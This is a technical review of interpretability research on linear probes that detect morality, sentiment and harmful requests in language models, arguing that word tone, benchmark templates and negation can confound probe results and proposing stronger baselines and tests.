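Word counts often reach a large share of a probe's above-chance performance for other concepts too. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) sorts questions into the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of how demanding a mental task is. Word counts got 73% right and probes 90%, against 16.7% for guessing, a share of 77%. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to assign short descriptions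 of personal situations to one of ten emotions, such as "furious" or "grateful". The best probe got 63.6% right, against 54.6% for word counts and 10% for guessing, a share of 83%. For sentiment, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.83 for word counts and 0.97 for a method based on activations, a share of 70%.

The same paper shows that a lexical floor depends on how many labelled sentences the word counter is trained on. In its toxicity data, word counts reached an AUROC of 0.836 with 500 labels and 0.904 with about 5,000. The word counter on the compositional pairs had only 320 training sentences, and few of the important words recur in them. Its floor of 0.63 therefore reflects what can be learned about those words from 320 sentences with no prior knowledge of English, whereas OLMo-2 was pretrained on trillions of tokens before its probe was trained on any labels.

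### Testing on a category left out of training

Reblitz-Richardson bases the argument for context on a second test, leave-construction-out transfer. The probe trains on three of the four categories (150 pairs) and then classifies the 50 pairs in the fourth, with each category left out in turn. Because the categories use mostly different contrast words, a probe that had only learned which words go with which label should fail.

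On the finished model, the probe's accuracy averaged 0.848, ranging from 0.80 to 0.91 over the four categories. This is almost as high as the 0.858 it reached when all four categories were in its training data. Word counts gave an accuracy of 0.598. They did better than 50% perhaps because some contrast words recur. For instance, "protect" marks the moral half of pairs in both the motive and the role-reversal categories.

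The untrained network lacked the ability, and its transfer was 0.55. Transfer rose to 0.667 at step 2,000 and 0.78 at step 5,000, then settled at about 0.82 by step 9,000. It had passed 0.70 by step 3,000, two thousand steps before the layer-averaged accuracy did, so the official onset of step 5,000 is probably late. Once the distinction appeared, the probe detected it best in layers 8 to 10, in the middle of the network.

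Reblitz-Richardson treats role reversal as the decisive category. According to the paper, both sentences in these pairs contain the same components, so only their arrangement can decide the label. Role reversal has the lowest floor, 0.57, and the largest lift, 0.28, with the probe reaching 0.85 when trained on the same category. When role reversal was left out of training, the probe still reached 0.81 on it.

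The published examples don't fit that description. One replaces "innocent" with "guilty", and the other has a senator add an amendment to "protect" whistleblowers in one half and to "expose" them in the other. Nobody changes roles in either. A real reversal would use the same words in a different order:

- The lifeguard left the party to save the swimmer.
- The lifeguard left the swimmer to save the party.

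Word counts cannot separate these two sentences. If every pair in the category were like this, the category's floor would be exactly 0.50, and a probe accuracy of 0.81 or 0.85 would be very strong evidence that the model combines words into a moral distinction. When the sentences contain "innocent" and "guilty", the probe might reach the same accuracy just by detecting those words.

### Unseen words with a familiar tone

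If a test pair differs only in contrast words that were not in the training set, a word counter gives both sentences the same label and scores 50%. The drop to 0.598 therefore reflects the word-counting method much more than the pairs. Any classifier that started with some information about English word meanings would do better.

The sentiment probe in the same study reached 0.976 from the same kind of activations, so OLMo-2 represents which words are pleasant. A moral probe trained on "protect" and "humiliate" could learn a direction for pleasantness, which would rank "safe" above "hurt" even though neither word was in the training data. The probe would transfer well without using any information about who did what to whom.

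Averaging over tokens makes this easy to see. Suppose for a moment that each token's activation depended only on the token itself. With n tokens in each half and a fixed vector v for each word, the probe's scores for the two halves would differ by

w·h₁ − w·h₂ = (1/n) × w·(v(safe) − v(hurt))

The shared words cancel. If w points towards pleasant words, the difference is positive, and the sentence about the safe sister scores as more moral than the one about the hurt sister. Real activations also contain information from the surrounding words, but the comparison with word counts cannot show whether the probe could reach 0.848 without that information.

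Reblitz-Richardson describes the contrast words as unmarked "or only weakly valenced in isolation". That is fair for "hidden", but much less so for "humiliate", "hurt", "deprive" and "guilty". The list of 47 forbidden words excludes the harshest vocabulary but still allows many ordinary negative words.

The paper prints eight sample pairs, two from each category, and in six of them the pleasanter word is on the moral side:

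| Category | Moral version | Immoral version | Pleasanter word on the moral side? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | protect | humiliate | Yes |
| Motive | welcome | unwelcome | Yes |
| Target | hungry | wealthy | No |
| Target | shivering child | bored heir | Unclear |
| Consequence | safe | hurt | Yes |
| Consequence | provide for | deprive | Yes |
| Role reversal | innocent | guilty | Yes |
| Role reversal | protect | expose | Yes |

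The last column is a judgement from ordinary usage, and others might judge a case or two differently. A person who saw only the changed words and always picked the more pleasant one as moral would be right on at least six of the eight pairs, or 75%, which is not far below the probe's 80% to 91% on categories left out of training. Eight hand-picked examples are far too few to estimate the figure for all 200 pairs, but they show that tone is a plausible explanation for the probe's accuracy.

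Some labels also seem to follow tone more closely than wrongness. A judge who accepts a gift to free a prisoner has taken a bribe even if the prisoner is innocent, but the dataset labels the act moral in that case. It labels giving bread to a wealthy stranger immoral, though few people would call this anything worse than a poor use of bread. A probe whose outputs match these labels is not obviously tracking right and wrong.

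The target category provides the best evidence that the probe detects more than word tone. The gift to the hungry stranger is labeled moral, even though hunger is unpleasant and wealth is pleasant. If most target pairs followed this pattern, a probe that detected only word tone and was trained on the other three categories would score well below 0.50 on this one. The probe scored at least 0.80 on every category, so if the printed pairs are typical, something beyond the tone of single words must be helping. That could be moral understanding, or it could be the pleasantness of the whole scene, since feeding a hungry person makes for a happier sentence than feeding a rich one. Separating wrongness from that kind of pleasantness requires sentences in which the events are pleasant or unpleasant independently of the moral label.

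### What the study leaves untested

The paper does not rule out word tone as a confound. It reports no control for tone, such as a baseline built from static word vectors or from ratings of how pleasant words are. It describes three standard checks on whether a probe relies on vocabulary. The first holds out every pair that contains a particular word. The second rewrites the test sentences in other words. The third uses sentences written so that a suspected surface feature no longer goes with the moral label.

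Reblitz-Richardson ran none of the three checks on the standard probe, leaving paraphrases to future work and arguing that the transfer result makes the other two unnecessary. A probe that relied on the identity of words, or on "any single surface feature", supposedly could not have transferred at 0.85. This argument holds for word identity but not for word tone, a single surface feature that would carry over from one category to another wherever the pleasanter word marks the moral half. The third check is still needed, with tone as the suspected feature.

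The timing of the result also doesn't show whether the moral probe relied on tone. Transfer first rose above the word-count level at step 2,000, the same snapshot as the sentiment probe's onset. This would be expected if the moral probe relied on tone, but many other abilities also appear early in training, and snapshots 1,000 steps apart are too coarse to separate them.

The compositional distinction is clearest in the middle layers, but a peak at layer 7 does not show that a probe there no longer relies on information about single words. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) warns against the common picture of a smooth progression from words in early layers to meaning in later ones. Its linear classifiers had more trouble identifying the input token from middle-layer activations, yet wording misled the models most often at those same depths on two test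 sets. Information about single words may therefore persist in the middle layers in a changed form.

### Baselines that already know what words mean

A fairer baseline for the probe would use the meanings of words but not how a sentence combines them. Static word embeddings, which give each word or token the same vector in every sentence, come close. A language model has its own set in the table that turns each input token into a vector before the first layer. Because words with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors, a classifier trained on the average of each sentence's vectors can generalise from "humiliate" to "hurt" without using context.

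Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, set out two ways to use such a baseline. The simpler one subtracts scores:

baselined performance = Perf(φ) − Perf(B)

Here φ is the activation, B is the static vector, and Perf is the performance of a probe trained on the input in brackets. Lift is the same calculation with word counts in place of B.

Subtraction can mislead when the two inputs hold different information. Hewitt and colleagues imagine a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only in the rare cases where the word itself leaves it open. A probe on this representation would score worse than one on static vectors, and the subtraction would come out negative, although the representation contains exactly what the static vectors lack. Their solution, conditional probing, gives the static vector to both probes:

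conditional performance = Perf([B; φ]) − Perf([B; 0])

The first probe receives the static vector concatenated with the activation, while the second receives the static vector concatenated with a row of zeros. Any improvement of the first probe over the second must come from the activation.

Subtraction and conditional probing gave different results for parts of speech on ELMo, the early language model that Hewitt and Liang also used. The second contextual layer added 0.16 bits of usable information by subtraction and 0.20 bits by conditional probing. The results were closer for the sentiment of film-review sentences, where the probe averaged over words, as moral probes often do. The first contextual layer added 0.18 bits by subtraction and 0.17 by conditional probing, and the second added 0.13 by either method. A balanced yes-or-no label carries one bit. Moral labels on whole sentences resemble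 sentiment labels more than parts of speech, so subtraction may well be adequate for them, but conditional probing takes little more work and removes the need to assume this.

To apply the test to the compositional pairs, one would average OLMo-2's input embeddings over each sentence, which gives 2,048 numbers, as many as an activation at layer 7 has. One would then train the same linear probe on three categories, test it on the fourth, and compare the result with 0.848. All the experiments in the original study took about six hours on one laptop, so computing power is no obstacle.

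A simpler baseline can score higher than a richer one. In the study of Bloom's taxonomy, whole-sentence vectors from a separate embedding model scored 62%, eleven points below word counts. Researchers would do best to report both word counts and static vectors, and to measure a probe's improvement over whichever scores higher.

Input embeddings may still understate the information the model has about single words. Tokenizers often split less common words into pieces, which the model must combine in its first few layers to represent anything like the word's meaning. A stricter baseline would run each word through the model by itself, record its activation at layer 7, and average these activations over the sentence. It would include all the model's information about individual words but none that comes from context.

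Neither of these baselines isolates tone. "Humiliate" is an unpleasant word that also names a way of wronging someone, and a static word vector can encode both facts. Human valence norms separate tone from moral meaning better. Psychologists compile them by asking people to rate thousands of single words from unpleasant to pleasant. A researcher can average the ratings of the words in each sentence and use that average as a classifier's only input.

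Together, the static and valence baselines would narrow down the explanation. The table shows some of the possible outcomes on held-out categories, for a probe that scores about 0.85:

| Static word vectors | Valence ratings | Likely explanation of the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.85 | About 0.85 | The tone of single words is enough |
| About 0.85 | About 0.60 | Word meanings are enough, but tone is not |
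| About 0.60 | About 0.60 | The probe uses something about how the words combine |

In the valence baseline, "prisoner" and "prison" lower the average rating of both halves of the judge pair, so a single cut-off for all sentences could label both immoral, even though "innocent" is much pleasanter than "guilty". Comparing the halves of each pair and counting how often the moral half has the higher average removes the effect of the shared words. The probe should then be scored the same way, because picking the better of two sentences is easier than judging each by itself.

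Rewriting the role-reversal category would be an even cleaner solution. In pairs like the two lifeguard sentences, both sentences contain the same words, so their word counts, static vectors and valence ratings are identical, and none of these baselines can beat 50%. Any probe accuracy above 50% would have to come from how the words are put together.

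## Benchmark phrasing, paraphrases and rewritten test items

A benchmark's phrasing can reveal the moral label even when no single word is loaded. Large benchmarks usually start from a few sentence templates, and crowdworkers fill in the gaps. If they fill them in differently for right and wrong items, a probe can learn the difference and do well on any test item that follows the same template. Researchers detect this template leakage by rewording the test items without changing what happens in them, then applying the same probe.

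Xu and colleagues tested their ETHICS probes on reworded items and found that the predictions correlated only weakly across rewordings, but they gave no figure. *Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) reports a probe whose accuracy fell from 100% to 59% on rewritten items, but that probe detects how someone frames a moral question rather than whether the act is wrong. Nobody has yet published how much accuracy a probe for wrongness loses when the phrasing changes.

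### How ETHICS items are built

ETHICS, which *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) introduced, has five subsets with a different template for each.

| Subset | Form of an item | What the label records |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | A short account, such as "I noticed the fruit was rotting, so I put it in my trash can" | Whether the act is wrong |
| Justice | A reason for treating someone differently, or a claim about what someone deserves | Whether the reason or claim is reasonable |
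| Deontology | A request and an excuse, such as refusing to fold towels because they itch | Whether the excuse is reasonable |
| Virtue | A description of behaviour, a separator, and a character trait | Whether the trait fits |
| Utilitarianism | Two scenarios | Which one is more pleasant |

Right and wrong items in a subset share a template, but the wording that fills it can still reveal the label. If crowdworkers tend to begin bad excuses with "No, I don't like..." and good ones with "No, I already...", a probe could sort the excuses by their first few words.

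A probe can also exploit label proportions. In the virtue subset, only one of the five traits offered for each behaviour fits, so always answering "no" scores 80%. A probe trained on several subsets at once could learn to answer "no" whenever an item contains the separator.

To limit such cues, the benchmark includes contrast sets, which are groups of very similar scenarios with different labels, and a harder test set that excludes items simple models classified too easily.

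Some items also test something other than ethics. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), in *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, relabelled 100 random items from each of the deontology, utilitarianism and virtue subsets. Anyone who knows what is physically impossible could answer 18% of the deontology items without ethical reasoning. Their labels differed from the crowdworkers' on 19% of the utilitarianism pairs. Those pairs are labelled only for pleasantness, so a "utilitarianism" probe trained on them is a valence probe by construction.

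### Probes for five ethical frameworks

Xu and colleagues trained a separate probe on each subset, in six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They put every item into a prompt that asked a question and offered the answers (A) and (B), then gave the probe the last token's activation. The question also differed between subsets, with justice prompts asking whether the scenario was just and utilitarianism prompts asking which scenario was preferable.

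The probe on Llama-3.3-70B scores 95% on virtue and 84% on utilitarianism, but these scores are closer after correcting for chance. If the virtue test items kept the ratio of one fitting trait in five, the baseline is 80%, and the probe covers 0.75 of the distance from there to 100%. For utilitarianism, Xu and colleagues randomised which scenario came first, so the baseline is 50% and the corresponding figure is 0.68. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, who trained as philosophers, matched the crowdworkers' labels on only 81% of a sample of 100 utilitarianism pairs, which is too small a sample to distinguish their agreement from the probe's 84%.

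Xu and colleagues then applied each probe to the other subsets. The deontology probe classified 67% of virtue items correctly, while the commonsense probe classified 51% of justice items correctly. They take this unevenness as strong evidence that models don't represent ethics on a single scale from good to bad.

The 67% may not reflect any transfer at all. If "no" is the right answer to four in five virtue items, a probe that ignores their content but happens to answer "no" 78% of the time also scores 67%:

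0.78 × 0.8 + 0.22 × 0.2 ≈ 0.67

Always answering "no" would score even higher. Reports of transfer accuracy therefore need to include either the label proportions of the target subset or a measure, such as AUROC, that does not depend on them.

### The paraphrase test

After submitting the paper, Xu and colleagues generated paraphrases of the test scenarios and compared each probe's predictions on the original and paraphrased versions. The correlation was low. They concluded that the probes rely partly on wording specific to the ETHICS templates, and that this qualifies every claim in the paper about representations of ethical frameworks.

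The paper gives neither the correlation nor the probes' accuracy on the rewordings, which makes the damage hard to judge. Correlation and accuracy are different things. Suppose the predictions are yes-or-no answers, the classes are equally common, and the probe errs equally often on each. Let a₁ be its accuracy on the originals and a₂ its accuracy on the rewordings. If its errors on the two versions are independent,

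correlation = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

A probe with 84% accuracy on both versions would have a correlation of 0.68 × 0.68, about 0.46, without losing any accuracy. If it never misjudged both versions of the same scenario, the correlation would be 0.36, the lowest possible without a loss of accuracy. For a probe with 95% accuracy on both versions, the figures are 0.81 and 0.80. Few people would call 0.8 a low correlation, so the more accurate probes very probably did lose accuracy, but the utilitarianism probe might not have.

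Rewording a test item can also change the model's own judgement, and a probe that read this judgement faithfully would change with it. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a colloquial first-person account and a formal third-person one can contain the same moral facts but resemble very different parts of a model's training data. Asking the model for its verdict on both versions would help distinguish a change in judgement from an effect of wording on the probe. The probe may be reading the verdict if its answer changes mostly where the verdict changes, but wording is the likelier cause if its answer changes while the verdict stays the same.

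A paraphrase can also change the facts by accident. "The towels make me itchy" is a weak excuse for not folding them, but "I'm allergic to the towels" is a fairly good one. Human raters should therefore relabel the rewordings before researchers count a changed prediction as a probe error.

In another check, Xu and colleagues added the probes' directions to the model's activations. This changed the model's preference for option A or B but did not make its ethical answers more accurate. The prompt format may explain this. The last token comes just before the model's answer, so its activation probably carries information about the letter the model will choose. On the utilitarianism pairs, the label is the letter of the more pleasant scenario. A probe could score well there by reading the upcoming letter, and adding its direction would then push the model towards one letter whatever the scenarios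 contained.

### Figures from harmful requests

The best published figures on phrasing come from a related concept, harmful requests. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious requests while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then had GPT-4o paraphrase the harmless versions to remove the original phrasing. The table shows the percentage of requests that probes classified correctly when their harmless training examples came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions.

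| Model | Source of requests | Original, malicious | Harmless, same phrasing | Harmless, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | AdvBench | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Gemma-3-4b | HarmBench | 98.6 | 24.5 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3 | 21.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5 | 36.5 | 100.0 |

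The Llama probe called 79% of the harmless AdvBench requests malicious when they kept the old phrasing, and only 4% after the paraphrase. Both versions were harmless, so the phrasing made most of the difference. (One sentence in the paper predicts low accuracy on the cleaned requests for a probe that understands harm, which would make sense only if they still counted as malicious. The rest of the analysis counts them as harmless, and the recovery after paraphrasing makes sense only on that reading.)

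The comparison doesn't include paraphrased versions of the original malicious requests. Without them, the right-hand column could also come from a probe that classifies anything GPT-4o paraphrased as harmless. The same probes failed on malicious requests from unfamiliar collections, which suggests they would also miss many paraphrased ones, but those collections differ in topic as well as phrasing.

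High scores on the original data did not require word order or sentence structure. A naive Bayes classifier that used only counts of words and short word sequences scored between 84% and 100%, and above 95% on most combinations of datasets.

### Does uneven transfer rule out surface cues?

In the first of two defenses of their probes, Xu and colleagues argue that if the probes had learned generic features, "transfer would be uniform", and it was not. This is a reasonable argument against a single cue that works equally well in all five subsets, but it does not rule out cues specific to particular templates, which is the kind the paraphrase test pointed to.

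An example with three invented subsets shows how such cues could produce uneven transfer. Each item has three surface cues, each pointing to "right" or "wrong". In subset P, cues 1 and 2 always match the label. In subset Q, only cue 1 does, and in subset R, only cue 3 does. All other cues are random. A probe trained on P gives equal weight to cues 1 and 2, while probes trained on Q and R each use only the cue that matches the label in their subset.

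| Trained on | Tested on P | Tested on Q | Tested on R |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| Q | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| R | 50% | 50% | 100% |

None of the probes detects anything about ethics. The probe trained on P scores 75% on Q because its two cues agree on half the items, which it classifies correctly, and conflict on the other half, where its accuracy is at chance. The probe trained on Q transfers perfectly to P, and nothing transfers between R and either P or Q.

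The second defence, that the results replicated in six models from four families, rules out the possibility that the probes are exploiting a quirk of one model, but not that they are exploiting cues in the ETHICS items. All six models processed the same items, so the results should replicate if the cues are there.

A fairer comparison between frameworks would use the same format for all. Reblitz-Richardson did this for the six moral foundations, with 40 pairs for each, all written and filtered by the same procedure. Differences between those six directions therefore can't come from separate templates, but they can still come from each foundation's vocabulary.

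### Crossing framing with verdict

Shi deliberately varied the template. In Shi's data, a moral question has a framing, which appeals to either a rule or consequences, and a verdict, which is the source benchmark's label of the act as acceptable or not. Rule-framed questions typically begin "Given the social rule that" and name the rule. Consequence-framed questions typically begin "Considering the outcomes and effects on those involved". The scenarios come from ETHICS; Moral Stories, a set of short narratives about breaking norms; and Social Chemistry 101, a collection of everyday social rules.

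This is a 2×2 factorial design, meaning that every framing occurs with every verdict. The 720 training items fill the four combinations equally:

| | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-framed | 180 | 180 |
| Consequence-framed | 180 | 180 |

Shi trained one probe to predict the framing and another to predict the verdict, in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives correlations at the layer that Shi selected for each model.

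| Model | Framing probe with framing | Framing probe with verdict | Verdict probe with verdict | Framing probe with verdict probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.899 | 0.025 | 0.856 | 0.030 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.875 | 0.002 | 0.888 | −0.032 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.978 | 0.007 | 0.909 | −0.021 |

Shi concludes from the near-zero correlations that the models don't place framing and verdict on a single axis of strictness. A single axis could not correlate at about 0.9 with both, because its squared correlations with two independent properties can't add up to more than 1. But the conclusion is modest, because the equal cells make framing and verdict independent in the data, and any two accurate probes for them would therefore produce almost uncorrelated scores. The same would have happened if Shi had crossed a question's language with its length.

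The correlations for Qwen also come from the items Shi used to train the probes. A probe with 3,584 weights could fit random labels on 720 items just as well, so accuracy on new items is better evidence. Qwen's framing and verdict probes both scored 100% on 240 held-out benchmark items.

A word counter scored 100% on the same items when classifying framing, so the wording of the question is enough to identify the framing, and a probe cannot improve on that baseline. Shi reports no word-count baseline for the verdict. A perfect score on the verdict is suspicious because Qwen itself answered only 61% of the questions correctly. The model may encode the information without using it in its answers, or the phrasing may also reveal the verdict. Training a word counter on the verdict labels would be a quick way to test the second explanation.

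### Thirty-two rewritten items

Shi then wrote 32 test items by hand, half about moral matters and half about legal ones, with phrasings that do not occur in the training sources. Twenty of the items form ten pairs, each presenting one scenario in two framings that have opposite verdicts. The classifiers in the next table are all meant to distinguish rule-framed questions from consequence-framed ones, so its figures don't measure how well they detect wrongness. Shi gives no result for the verdict probe on these items.

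| Framing classifier | Benchmark items | Rewritten items | Correct out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written keyword detector | 0.879 | 0.750 | 24 |
| Counts of single words (TF-IDF) | 1.000 | 0.500 | 16 |
| TF-IDF with two-word sequences | 1.000 | 0.438 | 14 |
| Activation probe, layer 10 of Qwen | 1.000 | 0.594 | 19 |

The probe's score of 0.594 is 19 items out of 32. A standard way to find the uncertainty of such a proportion is the Wilson interval:

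(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 19/32, n = 32 and z = 1.96, the 95% interval runs from about 0.42 to 0.74, which includes chance. Coin-flip guessing would get 19 or more items right about 19% of the time. The interval may be too narrow because the formula assumes independent items, and the paired items share scenarios.

The probe leads single-word counts, the stronger of the two baselines built from word sequences, by 0.094, or three items. Shi gives the probe's advantage over the strongest such baseline as 0.156, but that is its lead over the weaker one, which scored 0.438. If the probe got those three items right and matched the single-word baseline on all the others, a two-sided sign test would still give p = 0.25, and any other pattern of answers with the same lead would give a higher p. The result is compatible with the probe detecting something beyond template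 wording, but is very weak evidence that it does.

The keyword detector answered 24 items correctly, and its accuracy interval of 0.58 to 0.87 does exclude chance. Shi acknowledges that the probe does not beat it, and explains that some telltale words survive because a rewritten question must still indicate its framing. In one pair, about a doctor with a single dose of medicine, both versions begin with "Given that". The rule-framed version continues "the first-come-first-served allocation rule must be followed", while the other says how many more life-years the child would gain. A classifier that associates "Given" with rules would misclassify the second version, but a search for the word "rule" would get both right.

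Shi found that the probe's errors were concentrated in cases where the two framings open with similar phrases and in scenarios that contain explicit moral language. On neutral prompts with no framing phrase, the probe's scores did not predict whether the model would reason from rules or from consequences (r = −0.056). This also suggests that the probe mainly detects how the question is phrased.

### Transfer that follows the template

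Shi also trained the framing probe on all but one source and tested it on 60 items from the source left out.

| Source left out | Accuracy | Cosine similarity to the full probe's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | 1.000 | 0.731 |
| Moral Stories | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| ETHICS commonsense | 1.000 | 0.777 |
| ETHICS deontology | 0.517 | 0.835 |

Shi reports a mean of 0.967 without the deontology items and 0.854 with them, and attributes the failure to wording. In the deontology items, both framings begin with "Given that" followed by the excuse, and they differ only at the end of the question. The probe transferred to items with the familiar wording but dropped to chance on items without it.

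This is a real case of the P, Q and R example. Transfer was excellent to three sources and absent to the fourth, and question wording explains the difference without reference to ethical frameworks. The uneven transfer that Xu and colleagues found could have the same cause.

Shi takes the cosine similarities as evidence that the direction stays stable even where the probe fails. But some similarity is inevitable, because the full probe shares most of its training data with each of the others. Higher similarity also did not mean higher accuracy. Similarity was higher for the deontology items, where accuracy was at chance, than for Social Chemistry, where accuracy was perfect.

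### What a factorial design can control

Crossing two properties in equal numbers removes the correlation between them. In Shi's data, which crosses framing with verdict, a probe for either property therefore can't improve its accuracy by detecting the other. This is an advantage over ordinary benchmark data, and it requires little beyond some extra writing.

The protection covers only the properties that the researcher crosses. Shi did not cross framing with wording, so rule-framed training questions nearly always contain rule-like phrases, and we cannot tell from the data whether a probe detects the framing or the phrases. Shi also did not balance the framings within each source, so a probe can partly predict the framing from whether a scenario reads like Moral Stories or like ETHICS. The design also allows the verdict to vary with other differences between descriptions of acceptable and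 unacceptable acts, such as vocabulary and tone.

Wording needs to be varied separately from moral content. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) does this in a study of models' behaviour, combining five paraphrases of each scenario with five levels of a morally relevant quantity to give 25 cells. Within a level, the paraphrases keep every morally relevant feature and every number the same. One scenario is a chemical spill that grows from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school.

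Researchers could test a moral probe on the same kind of grid, using many scenarios. They would train it on four of the paraphrases, test it on the fifth, and rotate. If sᵢⱼ is the probe's score for paraphrase i at severity level j, two sets of averages are informative:

- the mean of sᵢⱼ over the paraphrases, for each level j
- the mean of sᵢⱼ over the levels, for each paraphrase i

If a probe tracks severity, its mean score should rise steadily across severity levels and be almost equal across paraphrases. If it tracks phrasing, the means should vary more across paraphrases than across levels. The paraphrases need to come from several writers or models, because five rewordings from one source may share the wording habits that the test is meant to remove.

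Even this grid would not control for tone, because the poisoned school is a graver harm than the contained breach and is also more unpleasant to read about in all five paraphrases.

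## Negation and sentences that mention a wrong without committing it

Unlike a paraphrase, negation changes the events a sentence describes while keeping most of its words. "I did not steal the money" describes no wrongdoing, but it has the same loaded word as a confession. A probe that relies on loaded words will flag both sentences, so negation tests for that reliance without a list of such words or sentiment ratings.

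There is little evidence from moral probes. An early method called MoralDirection handled negated and condemning sentences badly in 2022, on models that are now very old. A 2026 study tested negation in 16 models, but used stereotypes instead of misdeeds. Nobody appears to have published a test of how a wrongness probe trained on a current model classifies negated sentences about wrongdoing.

### Why fixed word weights fail

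The test works best when it includes good acts too, because leaving a good act undone can be wrong:

| | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| Bad verb | "I have stolen her wallet." (wrong) | "I have not stolen her wallet." (permissible) |
| Good verb | "I have returned her wallet." (permissible) | "I have not returned her wallet." (wrong) |

A classifier that gives each word a fixed weight can get at most three of the four sentence types right, because getting all four right would require "not" to lower the wrongness score in the top row and raise it in the bottom row. If the types are equally common in training, "stolen", "returned" and "not" each occur as often in wrong sentences as in permissible ones, so logistic regression learns nothing from them and scores 50%.

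The verb forms have to match for this to work. If the top row were "I stole her wallet" and "I did not steal her wallet", a word counter could separate the two by "stole" and "steal".

A linear probe has the same limitation if the model represents negation by adding one fixed vector n to the activation h. Negating a sentence would then change the probe's score by

w·(h + n) − w·h = w·n

This change is the same for "stolen" and "returned". *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports a "not" direction that begins to separate phrases from their negations in the early layers, but argues that addition alone cannot explain how models handle negation. If a linear probe at a given layer classifies all four wallet sentences correctly, the model has combined the verb with the negation by that layer. The combined information could still be about pleasantness, since a missing wallet is bad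 news whether it is described as "stolen" or "not returned".

A test set with only the top row is much weaker, because a probe could get everything right by treating "not" as a good word.

### Negated, condemned and reported wrongs

Sentences can also mention a wrong in order to condemn it or to report it.

| Case | Sentence | Does a wrong take place? | Does the speaker do wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
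| Committed | "I have stolen her wallet." | Yes | Yes |
| Negated | "I have not stolen her wallet." | No | No |
| Condemned | "Stealing her wallet would be despicable." | No | No |
| Reported | "The police said that a waiter had stolen her wallet." | Probably | No |

A sentence that calls stealing "despicable" contains two negative words, "stealing" and "despicable", so a probe that relies on word tone may give it a higher wrongness score than a sentence that describes someone stealing.

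Whether a probe should flag a report of a wrong depends on the probe's purpose. Reblitz-Richardson's training sentences, such as "She betrayed the woman", are reports by an uninvolved narrator, and their labels concern the act described. A probe trained on them should therefore flag the waiter's theft, but a monitor for users with harmful intentions should not flag a journalist who writes about it.

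Condemnations raise the same problem when the wrong has already happened. In "It was despicable of him to steal her wallet", the act is bad and the speaker's attitude is good, so before counting errors, researchers have to decide whether the label describes the act or the attitude. Plain negation is a cleaner test because "I have not stolen her wallet" describes neither a wrong act nor a bad attitude.

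### How MoralDirection scores a phrase

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, built MoralDirection for BERT, an early language model. The method does not fit a classifier to moral labels. It starts from a list of verbs that the researchers chose to cover good, neutral and bad actions, and has four steps:

1. Insert each verb into a set of question templates, giving questions such as "Should I lie?".
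2. Turn each question into a sentence embedding, which is one vector for the whole sentence, using a version of BERT tuned for that purpose. Average the vectors for each verb.
3. Run principal component analysis on the averages and keep the first component, m. This is the direction along which the verbs differ most.
4. Score any phrase by projecting its embedding u onto that direction, score = u·m, and rescale so that "killing people" gets −1.

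Since the templates are the same for every verb, the largest remaining difference between the vectors should be moral. The first component accounted for 25.64% of the variance. Its scores correlated with the yes-or-no answers of 29 students at r = 0.78, and with those of 234 online participants at r = 0.79. These results depended heavily on the choice of verbs. With random verbs, the first component explained 14.73% of the variance on average and correlated at best moderately with human answers.

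MoralDirection responds to some context. "Killing time" scored 0.4, and adding "a thief" to "helping" lowered the score from 0.5 to −0.2. On 966 pairs of statements from ETHICS, it picked the more acceptable one 84% of the time. Schramowski and colleagues later used it to steer another model away from toxic text. But the verbs that define the direction appear only in affirmative questions, and none of the paper's 26 tabulated sample phrases contains a negation.

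### Film subtitles and a moral questionnaire

*Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to Arabic, Czech, German, English and Mandarin. It used one small model per language and a multilingual model, XLM-R, all with 110 to 125 million parameters. On short phrases, the scores had correlations of 0.74 to 0.86 with the earlier human ratings.

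They then scored film subtitles in two languages at a time and looked for lines whose scores differed between translations. Some of the German-English examples are:

| Line | English model | German model | XLM-R in English | XLM-R in German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Traitors like you!" | +0.19 | −0.56 | +0.72 | −0.39 |
| "They're dying to meet you." | +0.73 | +0.44 | −0.31 | +0.52 |
| "I'll strangle you!" | −0.58 | −0.41 | −0.62 | +0.90 |
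| "Pure poison." | −0.71 | −0.61 | −0.69 | +0.65 |

Hämmerl and colleagues suspect that "like you" made the insult look friendly in English. The last score in the table is probably due to the German word for poison, "Gift", being spelled like the English word "gift".

These examples can't be used to estimate an error rate, because they come from the 500 sentence pairs with the largest score differences for each combination of models. This selection also misses errors where both translations get the same wrong score, as would happen if the scoring ignored "not" in English and "nicht" in German. The paper names negation as a recurring problem, but none of its 13 printed subtitle examples contains a negation.

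The evidence about negation comes mainly from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks people how far they agree with various moral statements. Hämmerl and colleagues expected a positive score for any statement that a person who cares about the relevant value would agree with. Earlier work had shown that language models struggle with negation, so the researchers removed "not" or "never" from two statements and "a lack of" from two more, and flipped the sign of the score where this reversed the meaning. These changes made the results more coherent.

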